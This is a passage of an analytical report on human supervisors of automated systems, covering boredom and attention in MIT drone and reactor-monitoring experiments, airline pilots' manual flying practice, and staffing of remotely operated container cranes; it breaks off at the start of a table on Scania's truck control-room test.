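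Boredom probably explains part of this activity. Some of it was an attempt to win, since there was a prize for the best score and an extra search might find a target sooner. People had also replanned more often than the software prompted them to in the earlier ten-minute missions, when prompts came only every two minutes, and ten minutes is hardly long enough for serious boredom.

An employer should expect idle operators to find something to do, and whether that helps depends on what they find. Mary Cummings, who supervised the thesis, told MIT News that occasional busywork might help keep operators engaged.

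### How self-made work can do harm

Hart fitted a separate equation to each part of the mission to see which volunteers did well. The search score combines how many targets a person found with how quickly they found them, and runs from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). With utilisation written as a fraction, the equation is:

search score = 0.906 − 4.282 × utilisation

An increase of ten percentage points in utilisation was therefore associated with an improvement of about 0.43. For destroying hostile targets, the same increase was associated with an improvement of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both jobs needed a person because the software could not label targets or approve launches.

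The software handled most of the tracking, and there extra activity went with worse results:

share of time tracked = 0.998 − 0.637 × utilisation + 0.131 × directed attention

In this equation, ten extra points of utilisation were associated with a loss of about 6.4 points of tracking, and ten extra points of directed attention with a gain of 1.3. It therefore predicts the best tracking from operators who watch closely and interact very little.

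The planner had to send a vehicle back to each moving target often enough not to lose it. Volunteers lost about one target each on average, and those who kept editing their targets tracked them less well. When a volunteer reopened the schedule and added a search, the new task could push another one off the plan. Hart attributes the poorer tracking to interruptions of this kind, which delayed the planner in assigning vehicles to targets.

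The most active people also gave less accurate answers when the command center asked about the mission. Being more active had not improved their understanding of the mission, or at least not in a way they could report.

The harm to tracking was modest. For someone with average attention and 18 per cent utilisation, the top of the range, the equation still predicts tracking for about 93 per cent of the available time. The equation explains only 19 per cent of the variation between people. Cause and effect could also partly run the other way, since a volunteer who has lost a target has good reason to order more searches.

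Still, the mechanism is believable and would apply to other fleets. A bored operator who keeps reordering warehouse robots' jobs may replace a plan with a worse one. Routine work that doesn't affect the fleet, such as recording demonstrations on a separate robot, avoids this danger, though the 1996 cockpit experiment suggests it may not improve monitoring.

### The distracted runner-up

The overall score combined searching and destroying on a scale from 0 (best) to 8 (worst). The winner, a 19-year-old student, scored 0.23. She sat in a silent room and gave the interface her undivided attention for 75 per cent of the session.

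The runner-up, who scored 0.28, spent about two hours debating politics with another volunteer, with his back to his screen. But he turned round to check his mission about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was debating looked at a project on her laptop, and she did not finish among the top eight.

Published accounts disagree about how distracted he was. Hart's table lists his attention as directed for 45 per cent of the time, divided for 18 and distracted for 37. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, gives 37 per cent directed and 45 per cent distracted, which looks like the same two numbers swapped. Mastracchio and colleagues put his distraction at almost one-third, and MIT News gives 30 per cent for the "next-best performers" as a group. Hart's thesis is the most reliable source because its text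 agrees with its table.

Mastracchio and colleagues also state that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. In the thesis, only three were, at 37, 43 and 35 per cent. Four cannot be right if the runner-up was distracted for less than a third of the time, as the journal abstract reports, because the top performer was distracted for only 12 per cent.

His habit suggests that people in a blended job can do something else and still look after a fleet if they check it often enough, but he is one person, and the researchers noticed his strategy only after seeing his score. The volunteers in sixth and seventh place were distracted for about 70 per cent of the session and still did well. With four targets to find and at most two to destroy, luck must have affected the ranking. The vehicles also moved so slowly that little could go wrong in 86 seconds, whereas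 a delivery robot can roll into a road in far less time.

MIT News reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment cannot show that, because every volunteer had distractions available. Across all 30 volunteers, those with more directed attention tended to score better, although the correlation (0.37) narrowly missed statistical significance.

### A reactor alarm after hours of waiting

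Another experiment from the same laboratory did include a group without distractions. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people each monitor a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours. Apart from small chores, such as copying down readings every half hour, they waited for a single alarm, which came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. They then had to clear it by following a written procedure designed to take 20 minutes. Only half could use the internet, phones and books while they waited.

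Fourteen of the 18 people without these distractions cleared the alarm, compared with eight of the 18 with them. Among those who succeeded, the average time was about 41 minutes without distractions and 68 minutes with them, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

Long waits also seemed to hurt performance. The success rate was 92 per cent for the earliest alarm, 58 per cent for the middle one and 33 per cent for the latest. The last figure is not a fair comparison, because those volunteers had only 30 minutes left in the session when the alarm came. The drop between the first two groups is harder to explain by a lack of time.

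This experiment resembles fallback duty more closely than the drone mission does, because the volunteers waited for hours and then had to do something difficult. It is a warning to employers who would let operators amuse themselves between calls. But the difference in success rates was only just significant, and the researchers suspect that brief training and confusing procedures made the results more variable. They also found that how long a person was distracted before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it, though one would expect it to if wandering attention during the wait caused the failures. Perhaps the phones and books instead slowed people down after the alarm.

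Removing distractions did not make people attentive either. Volunteers without phones or books often looked around the laboratory instead. A policy like Aurora's may therefore improve the response to an emergency but do little to keep operators attentive beforehand.

The difficulty of the emergency may explain why distraction seemed to harm reactor operators but not some drone supervisors. In *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, Gao simulated how attention and performance change during long, quiet work and compared the simulation with data from three experiments. Low attention hurt performance more when the task was difficult. If this explanation is right, the employer should choose routine work based on the hardest call operators are likely to get, even if nearly all the calls are easy.

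### Alerts instead of work

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to prompt the runner-up's habit in other operators. Nine MIT students supervised the same kind of simulated fleet in two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session, they heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The chimes were meant to make the students return their attention to the mission periodically, and their number rose and fell in a regular cycle regardless of what was happening in the mission.

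The students also made work for themselves. Their utilisation was 14.6 per cent, although the mission required only 2.1 per cent. The chimes had no significant effect on their activity, attention or scores, which were if anything lower with the chimes. Some students found it confusing to be reminded to pay attention when they were already working.

These students hardly needed reminding, since they were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the first experiment. Mkrtchyan, in *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, calls them exceptional performers and recommends a more diverse group for the next experiment. Even they became less attentive in their second session. Several attributed this to knowing the system better, and an operator in a real job has hundreds of sessions to get used to it.

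The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, who was distracted for 31 per cent of the session with them. He was the only student whose attention rose and fell significantly with the chimes. He did better than the group's average with them and worse without them, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues take as a sign that the chimes helped.

But his own score was lower with the chimes than without them. The session with chimes was his first, so practice may have hidden a real benefit. The chimes may also have done nothing. Even then, testing nine people separately would give about a one in three chance of at least one significant correlation. This result gives little reason to install alerts yet, though they are worth testing on people who struggle to pay attention.

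An alert also differs from a job because it only brings the operator's eyes back to the screen, where there may still be nothing to do. The researchers in these experiments never gave people a second task that mattered to anyone else. Volunteers could put down a book or abandon an argument without consequence, unlike an operator halfway through a recording. But useful work might hold off boredom better than a phone does. A fair test would give some supervisors real routine work and others none, then have a robot fail while each group is supervising.

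### Who needs added work

The chimes confused students who were already paying attention, and compulsory routine work might bother similarly attentive operators. It might help operators a lot if their attention wanders, but it does little for those who can watch a quiet fleet for four hours. An employer would want to know in advance which operators would benefit.

Personality tests don't seem to predict performance well. Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the first experiment. In the second, Mkrtchyan and colleagues found only a marginal link between conscientiousness and scores, and only in the session without chimes. The best and worst performers had the same result on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom.

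The effect of video game experience is no clearer. In Hart's equation, regular players scored about half a point lower at destroying targets, on the scale from 0 to 2. Hart suggests that they need constant stimulation. Six of the top eight volunteers were not regular players, but that is about what one would expect by chance, since two-thirds of the whole group were not regular players.

Cummings also pointed out that conscientious people might be good at watching but hesitate when it was time to fire a weapon. Similarly, operators on fallback duty who stay patient through a quiet shift might not decide quickly when a robot needs help. An employer who hires for patience may still need to give operators practice at rescues.

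Recent work on robot operators gives another reason not to sort people by a quick test. Zhou and colleagues recorded where 12 people looked while they watched videos of two robots for eight minutes. Some concentrated on a few camera views, and others spread their attention widely. But the robot actions that drew people's eyes were much more similar among those who watched the same kind of scene than among those who watched different scenes. Precise handling of objects attracted attention, while driving around and standing idle did not.

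One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck and became interested again when it seemed to find a new object. Such boredom could be a problem for fallback duty, since a stuck robot often needs help.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention is not a fixed personal trait and depends partly on how easily people can tell what a robot is trying to do. Their evidence is limited because each participant saw a different pair of clips and had to talk aloud while watching. If they are right, the same operator might need routine work to stay attentive with one fleet but not with another. An employer could test this by planting a few requests for help on quiet shifts and comparing how well each operator handles them with and without routine work.

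## Airline pilots who fly by hand on ordinary flights

Unlike the volunteers in the drone experiments, who could not steer their vehicles even when they were bored, airline pilots can take manual control, and they provide probably the longest-running field example of a return to it. Some pilots switch off the autopilot on routine flights and fly by hand so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails. The practice seems to preserve skill at controlling the aircraft, but there is much less reason to think it preserves skill at working out what has gone wrong, which a remote operator may need more.

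*Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), a paper from the airline trade association IATA, estimates that pilots have automation engaged 90 to 95 per cent of the time. They mostly fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and take-off may also become automated. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed conditions for an automated take-off system billed as the first on commercial passenger jets.

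### What regulators advise

The American policy goes back to a safety alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA argued that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills and could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It asked airlines to make sure pilots had opportunities to fly by hand.

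A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further, advising airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights. The FAA kept this advice in a later circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), and added that an airline that insists too much on automation may weaken its pilots' manual skills. The FAA still lists the circular as active, but it is not legally binding.

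The main recent change came in June 2025, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). EASA encourages hand flying on ordinary flights "when feasible". But it notes that the American circular allows for extensive hand flying, and it asks airlines to assess carefully the conditions under which pilots may practise. European airlines' policies range from full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Comparing pilots from airlines at the two extremes would be a good test of whether routine hand flying maintains manual skills.

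Both agencies favour practising hand flying when workload is low, and using the autopilot when pilots are busy or when the airspace or procedure requires it. This rules out hand flying in high-altitude airspace where vertical separation is reduced, which covers most of a long cruise, and on some approaches with very tight navigation tolerances.

Whether to fly by hand in a given set of weather, traffic and fatigue conditions is mostly a matter of judgement. The FAA lists all three among the things a crew should weigh, along with the time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. It tells airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. EASA is stricter about traffic and requires pilots to use automation in congested airspace.

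The airline writes the policy, and under the American guidance the captain decides on each flight whether to fly by hand. Manufacturers' guidance reprinted by IATA also requires both pilots to agree. This is a sensible safeguard, since the tired people in the cockpit experiments seemed to judge their own need for automation badly, and a colleague may notice fatigue that a pilot does not.

The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. For robot operators, by contrast, a fixed schedule looked like the safer default. Discretion makes more sense for pilots because traffic or weather can make hand flying unwise within minutes, and an aircraft cannot stop and wait. However, pilots with this discretion may choose not to practise.

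### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots controlled the aircraft, and separately tested the thinking that flying requires. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a simulator around an airport that most of them did not know. A copilot employed by the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

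To test control, the researchers had pilots follow a programmed route with different amounts of help. In one condition, the autopilot flew. In another, the pilot held the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the hardest condition, the pilot had neither and flew from the basic instruments. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale.

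The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, they missed one of 48 assigned altitudes on autopilot and five of 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy climb away from an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

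Eleven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two practised with both off. Recent practice made no significant difference to their control during the arrival or the approach. With so few pilots, though, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the aircraft's position and route, and had pilots navigate by radio beacons. All sixteen had learned to do this early in their training, but none had kept it up. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

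Fifteen pilots tuned the first beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot said each time that something was wrong, but many did not compare the suspect instrument with the others in the cockpit.

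| Fault | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading into an error | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings false | 94% | 94% | 94% |

For the airspeed fault, the error was slowing down until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times. The figure in the last column is high because most pilots eventually diagnosed the fault, but it doesn't show how long they struggled first.

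About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 12 per cent with the flight director and 7 per cent on basic instruments. Hand flying therefore seems to hold pilots' attention while they are doing it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but they controlled the aircraft no worse. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation and diagnosis skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them if they stop paying attention to it. This is plausible, but the correlations come from sixteen people and could have another cause. Someone who is easily distracted might both daydream more and diagnose faults badly, regardless of how they use the autopilot.

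### Rust that serious errors don't reveal

A larger experiment found a clearer effect of recent practice on control. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, stayed on the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent flying predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience or time since flight school did.

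The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, while the larger experiment measured how far pilots strayed. A pilot can become noticeably rusty long before making a serious error. Other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots may explain part of the gap between fleets, because pilots were not randomly assigned to them.

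*Flying the Needles* recommends either more training or a mix of long-haul and short-haul flying. The second remedy resembles rotating a robot operator between a quiet fleet and a busy one. Rotation preserves practice without creating extra manual work, but the employer needs to have a busy fleet.

Extra staff can make the shortage of practice worse. Very long flights carry additional pilots so that the crew can rest, but the pilots still share only one take-off and one landing. The FAA asks airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls. A robot company that adds people to its night shift as a precaution will have the same problem, because each person will handle fewer interventions.

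### Practising control and practising diagnosis

These experiments suggest that routine practice improves the skill it exercises. An operator who drives a robot around a warehouse for an hour practises steering. If the robot later stops because two of its sensors give conflicting readings, diagnosing the problem may be harder than steering. Easy manual work can therefore leave people confident and quick with the controls but no better at diagnosing a rare failure.

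This is an inference, because Casner and colleagues did not compare the diagnoses of pilots who often flew by hand with those of pilots who seldom did. It fits an older experiment they describe, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

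Accident records are also consistent with this. According to the FAA, reports show a pattern of weak cognitive skills leading to manual flying errors during abnormal events. In the 35 fatal accidents of the past five years, IATA found deficiencies in communication, leadership, problem solving and situational awareness even more often than in manual control.

Hand flying might at least help pilots notice a fault sooner, as doing the gauge task by hand did in the 1996 experiment. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft in which an engine slowly lost power or ice slowly built up. Each pilot faced each problem twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot.

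Pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The late detections matter more than the averages. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two seem to have been skilled enough to correct for the ice without realising it, which masked the fault.

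The control column in this simulator moved whenever the autopilot steered. Two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on it while the autopilot flew through the ice did not notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the other seven. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. Still, letting operators feel what the automation is doing could be a cheap partial substitute for having them do the work themselves. Robot companies could try this with controllers that move along with the robot.

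Pilots who noticed a problem could not always diagnose it. Only six of the 20 pilots named ice as a plausible cause, and many blamed a jammed control surface or shifting cargo.

An employer who wants operators to stay good at diagnosis probably has to let them practise on a variety of problems. Seven of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, and they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. On ordinary calls where delay does no harm, a robot company could hide the software's explanation of the problem until the operator has proposed one. Operators would then practise diagnosing the faults that actually occur.

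How much help operators get during manual work matters for the same reason. Casner and colleagues think that following a flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows the pilot what to do. Teleoperation may have the same weakness when software suggests each path or grasp.

### The risk on the flight itself

One objection to hand flying is that passengers on today's flight bear a risk so that the pilot will be better on some future flight. EASA says automation makes flying more precise and leaves crews more attention for monitoring, and a pilot who switches it off gives up some of both. IATA attributes 63 of the 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 to manual handling errors. Either side could cite this figure, because it does not separate pilots who chose to fly by hand from those who had to.

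Supporters reply that the pilot chooses a quiet moment, a second pilot is watching, and either can usually turn the autopilot back on by pressing a button. The FAA wants the second pilot to take over other tasks as far as possible so that the pilot flying can concentrate. Pilots who never practise still have to fly by hand sometimes, and may have to do so for the first time in months when there is a fault and the weather is bad.

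The safest parts of a flight are not the most useful for practicing hand flying. Holding a large aircraft straight and level in cruise teaches little, and airspace rules mostly forbid doing it by hand anyway. Pilots learn more from departures and arrivals, which involve turns and speed changes close to the ground. According to IATA's sample policy, these are also the times when a crew has the least time to catch a deviation. An airline can reduce the risk by choosing good weather and light traffic, but removing all the difficulty would also remove most of the benefit.

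EASA asks airlines to track the number, size and pattern of deviations in their flight data and adjust their hand-flying policies accordingly. A robot company could do this more easily than an airline, because it can compare damage and delays on tasks that operators did by hand with those on similar tasks that robots did themselves. It would also need to test whether manual practice improves rescues, because otherwise it would be measuring only the drawbacks.

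### Where the comparison with robot operators fails

An airliner has two pilots, so one can practise flying by hand while the other monitors. A remote operator covering forty robots usually has no such partner, so a control room would have to add the supervision that makes hand flying acceptable in a cockpit. The pilots in the 2014 experiment got no advice from their copilot, so their results may be a better guide to a lone remote operator than to a real crew.

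Pilots also sit inside the aircraft. When they flew by hand in the 2025 experiment, 13 of the 20 first noticed the failing engine from the way the aircraft moved. A remote operator usually has only a screen, perhaps with a delay, and may benefit less from an hour of manual control. But a remote operator is in no physical danger and can often stop the robot to think. Practice is also much less risky on a slow robot in an empty aisle than on an airliner full of people.

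The largest difference between pilots and remote operators may be training. The pilots who kept their control skills had learned them thoroughly and used them for years, and they still fly some take-offs and landings by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines start to train pilots less thoroughly in manual flying. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the next generation of plant operators. A remote operator who joined after the robots became reliable may never have driven one enough to develop the skill, and would first need a long period of teleoperation rather than an occasional refresher.

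## Container cranes and trucks: routine and exceptional work at one desk

Container ports have paired automated cranes with remote operators since the 1990s. Operators routinely loaded and unloaded road trucks, and they also dealt with whatever went wrong. At the most automated terminals, the cranes now load and unload trucks automatically, which leaves operators with little but fallback duty. An employer may then give each operator many more cranes. Ports did not set out to combine the two kinds of work, and nobody seems to have measured whether operators handled problems better while they still had routine work.

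### How an automated yard divides the work

A ship-to-shore crane on the quay lifts containers off a ship, and vehicles carry them to the yard. There, stacking cranes, which are tall frames spanning a block of containers, store them until a truck comes. A stacking crane can lift, move and restack containers by itself. The delicate part is lowering a heavy container onto a truck at the landward end of the block, with the driver close by.

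Konecranes, a Finnish crane maker, says on its product page *Remote Operating Station (ROS)* that people must load and unload the trucks for safety reasons. They do this from a control room, while the stacking is automated. Dennis Daggett, a leader of the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, described the same division in a 2024 post quoted in Blenkey's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*. He said 95 per cent of the cranes' work was automated and an operator stepped in only for the container's last six feet onto the truck. Daggett was arguing against buying more of these cranes, and he asked how long it would be before employers automated the last six feet too.

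Henriksson, a technology manager at the automation supplier ABB, wrote in *Next level remote operations* (2018) that stacking cranes could now load and unload road trucks automatically. Henriksson preferred to call the operator's job remote supervision from then on, because the cranes needed an operator only for exceptions.

When operators landed every container themselves, the easy landings gave them practice all day for the hard ones. They judged heights through a camera and saw straight away whether the container had settled properly. Once the crane lands containers itself, operators get only the landings it could not manage, a very pure case of Bainbridge's leftover work.

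Not every terminal has gone this far. A session note from World Cargo News describes remote work that ranges from a few seconds of supervision per crane cycle to completing whole moves. Some operators sit in full crane chairs and others at ordinary office desks. But the trend toward more automation is fairly clear. In May 2026, Transport Journal reported that Konecranes had automated long-distance travel for its rubber-tyred yard cranes so that it needs no human supervision. The company's wider concept is a fully automated crane with no physical barriers around the truck area, so the safety reason for having an operator handle truck landings may not last.

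On the quay, Henriksson proposed splitting the work differently. The checker, who traditionally stands by the crane and records containers, would move to the control room and could cover more than one crane. When a container could not come off the ship as planned, the crane operator would skip it and carry on while the checker sorted out the problem. The checker would then have a kind of blended job, keeping routine records and solving exceptions. The crane operator would keep the hands-on work but lose some practice at solving problems. This makes sense if the exceptions are mostly about paperwork and loading plans, but less so if they require a good feel for the crane.

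### How many cranes each operator covers

ABB, which sells the equipment, states that one operator can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes at a time. Ship-to-shore cranes still need a lot of manual work, and ABB says they usually have one operator each. Both figures count operators on duty. ABB adds that each operator covers fewer cranes if a terminal chooses to keep parts of the process manual.

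An operator's account gives a much lower number. Eric Gonzales works at Long Beach Container Terminal in California, which Port Technology International's *Watch ABB’s Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video* calls the first fully automated container terminal in the United States. He describes three desks "babysitting" 32 cranes, which he calls "quite a big number". That is about 11 cranes per operator if one person sits at each desk. He also mentions helping with ships, trains and the loading and unloading of trucks, so these desks may have more to do than ABB's figure assumes. ABB made the video as publicity, but it has no obvious reason to understate the ratio.

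One would expect a gap between 11 and 25 if 25 is a ceiling. The gap also shows how routine work limits the ratio. If each landing takes an operator 30 seconds and each crane serves a truck every five minutes, one operator could cover at most ten cranes, with no time left for anything else. An employer who wants 25 has to automate most of the landings first.

Independent research offers little evidence on whether 11 or 25 cranes is a reasonable load. *Enhancing the user experience of the crane operator* (2012), a field study with Konecranes, drew on 12 interviews and observations at two terminals. Operators worked in crane cabins at one terminal and remotely at the other, where they typically handled only the trucks. Remote work involved more uncertainty, while cabin work involved more fast-changing demands, which the researchers call dynamism. *The Impacts of Different Work Locations and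 Levels of Automation* (2022) reports interviews with eight operators at an Indonesian terminal who had worked both ways. Moving to a desk and adding automation each had good and bad effects on their experience of the job.

In *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Improving Depth Perception with Remote Crane Operators* (2024), seven remote operators moved ten containers with each of several displays. Showing the load's shadow, or lines running from its edges, reduced collisions and perceived workload. The experiment did not vary the number of cranes, so it does not show how workload changes when one operator handles more of them.

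The closest evidence on how many requests one operator can handle at once comes from automated road vehicles. Colley (2025) tested three ways of helping such vehicles with 23 people, who each handled between one and four requests at a time. They could manage several at once, but their performance suffered. An operator with 25 cranes rarely has 25 simultaneous requests, and even four might be unusual at a well-run terminal.

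Cabin operators who move to a desk may also find it hard to leave the crane alone. In Port Technology International's *Watch Part Two of ABB’s #RemoteCraneOperators Series*, Ben den Otter, who went from a cabin to a control room in Rotterdam, describes wanting to interfere and take over. He had to learn to let the crane do its job, which he found difficult at first. Bainbridge's night operators apparently felt the same way about their plant. Den Otter had years of habit, but an operator hired straight into the control room might not feel that urge or have the skill to act on it.

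### A contract that keeps operators on the controls

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have bargained for a very different ratio. Their master contract for 2024 to 2030, published by the employers' alliance USMX, allows companies to operate new yard cranes remotely, but the operator must control the horizontal and vertical movement of cargo when a crane loads or unloads a vessel or a truck. When a terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time, each new crane needs at least one operator. When it serves only ships, the two sides negotiate the number locally. The contract bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes.

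The union wanted to protect jobs, and these clauses don't concern attention or skill, but they still guarantee that operators of new cranes keep doing the routine part of the work by hand. This takes many more operators by ABB's standards, with one crane per operator on watch during busy periods instead of 25.

Some of the saving remains. An employer with remote yard cranes no longer has to send drivers out to the machines, which saves time at shift changes, according to a March 2025 account from Lloyd's List. Fortune (2025) described the bargain as giving ports more leeway to modernise in exchange for hiring new workers when they do.

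The rule covers only yard cranes that terminals install after the signing. Existing rail-mounted cranes keep their current staffing. At a terminal with such cranes in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video feed, and employers can already assign them several cranes at a time, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The union also won a promise of one extra job per semi-automated crane. In New Jersey, however, those workers will maintain the cranes, so the added jobs won't give operators more hands-on work or fewer cranes.

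The employers deny that fewer operators per crane means fewer jobs overall. In a statement that Blenkey reprints, they describe a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing rail-mounted cranes and went from about 600 workers a day to nearly 1,200. Even if this is right, it concerns the size of the whole workforce, and a terminal can hire hundreds more people and still have a few operators who rarely use the controls.

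Over the next few years, the same coast will probably have old cranes whose operators each cover several machines and new cranes with one operator each. A study could compare how well the two groups of operators handle a bad landing. It would have to allow for differences between the cranes, but it would be a better test than anything the ports have produced so far.

### Is idle time waste or rest?

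Under the heading "Idling is loss", Konecranes estimates that operators of ordinary manned yard cranes are idle for about 20 per cent of their working time, because each is tied to one crane and must wait when it has nothing to lift. The company's remedy is to pool operators in an office, where they connect to whichever crane needs them. *Case Konecranes* makes the same argument but acknowledges that remote operators lose some of the natural feel of the machine.

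Thomas Gylling of Konecranes told Hughes, in *Off the dock*, that pooling raises operators' productivity by at least 25 per cent. An operator who had been idle 20 per cent of the time would get 25 per cent more done by working 100 minutes out of every 100 instead of 80. The estimate therefore assumes that pooling removes all idle time, unless operators were idle more than 20 per cent of the time to begin with, as Gylling believes they often are. If pooling only halved idle time from 20 per cent to 10, the gain would be 12.5 per cent.

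Thomas Rucker, who runs operations at the Manzanillo terminal in Panama, told Hughes that every operator dreams of zero idle time but that some will always remain. Maintenance, the mix of cargo and the way a yard stacks its containers cause some of it. Rucker added that a 25 per cent gain requires enough containers to move.

Gylling concedes that operators may come under more stress if they have no idle time. Fredrik Johanson of ABB would deal with this by giving them enough breaks, which are easier to arrange in a control room because a colleague can take over the cranes. Rucker thinks the stress depends on how much of the work the cranes do alone. His terminal has seen less absenteeism since moving its yard operators indoors, which he credits to staffing the control room with driven "A-type personalities". That is encouraging, but because he selected operators this way, it is weak evidence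 of how an average crane operator would cope.

None of them measured stress, so the dispute is largely one of opinion. Laboratory studies of vigilance give some support to those who are worried, because short breaks and interruptions helped people who had to keep watching, and a pause between lifts may help in a similar way. A pool with no slack also has nobody free when a crane gets into trouble, however alert the operators are.

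But these operators were busy for 80 per cent of the day, whereas the MIT drone supervisors' required tasks took up less than 2 per cent of their time. Filling the remaining fifth of a crane operator's demanding day could well be tiring, while the same amount of extra work on a nearly empty night shift probably would not be. Employers should therefore not treat port managers' worries about stress as an argument against giving idle operators more to do.

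Gylling and Johanson both suggest widening the job instead of just adding more lifts. Gylling mentions planning, troubleshooting and back-office tasks, and Johanson describes teams whose members rotate between jobs. This comes close to a deliberate blended job, and most planning can be interrupted. The added work would keep an operator occupied and perhaps better informed about the yard, but it would do little to maintain the skill of landing a container, which automation takes away.

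Rucker also mentions a failure that practice would not help with. If the connection to an automated crane goes down, the crane stops completely and operators can't operate it remotely, so somebody has to repair the link or go out to the crane. A manned crane can still work at a reduced rate, with instructions by radio, when the terminal's main computer system goes down.

### Sharing specialists between ships

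Pooled operators can also serve machines that are far apart. Many small ports on the Norwegian coast have no container cranes, so ships that call there carry their own cranes and operators. Nordahl, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can remotely operated cranes solve recruitment challenges due to crane operator shortage?*, point out that these operators have specialised work only while the ship is in port. Ships spend much of their time sailing, and shipping companies are struggling to recruit enough crane operators.

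The researchers propose fitting the ships' cranes for remote control and putting the operators in a center on shore. When one ship leaves port, its operator could start unloading another. They simulated the schedule of North Sea Container Line's fleet to see whether fewer operators could serve all its ships.

This fills a specialist's day with existing work they trained for and gives them more practice at it, which a yard operator doesn't get from back-office tasks. It works only because the cranes still need a person for every lift. If unloading were automated, the operators on shore would wait for exceptions, as the stacking-crane operators do.

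The saving depends on port calls not coinciding. If each ship were in port a quarter of the time, one operator could serve four ships, but only with a perfectly staggered timetable. In practice the company would have to employ some spare operators, delay some ships or change their schedules. Somebody else might also have to take over the work the operators used to do on board while the ship was at sea.

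### Scania's control-room experiment

In ports, the supplier or the terminal usually decides what the operator does. The Swedish truck maker Scania coordinated an experiment in which one person moved between several roles. The project ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included a test with fifteen people, according to *Heavy Automated Vehicle Operation Center (HAVOC)*, a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund it.

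All fifteen participants worked at Scania. Eleven were developing automated or remotely operated vehicles, and only one was a control-room operator. After about 15 minutes of training, each spent roughly an hour and a half in charge of ten simulated trucks running between two freight hubs. The participants' task was to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond when one needed help.

The job had three parts. In assessment, the operator watched the fleet and looked into problems. In assistance, the operator made a decision for a truck that went on driving itself. In remote driving, the operator steered the truck. Participants did the first two parts at a desk with a mouse and keyboard and the third at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, and they rolled between the desks on an office chair.

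The researchers staged five events along the route. After each one, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they thought they had done.

| Event | What the operator had to do | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|
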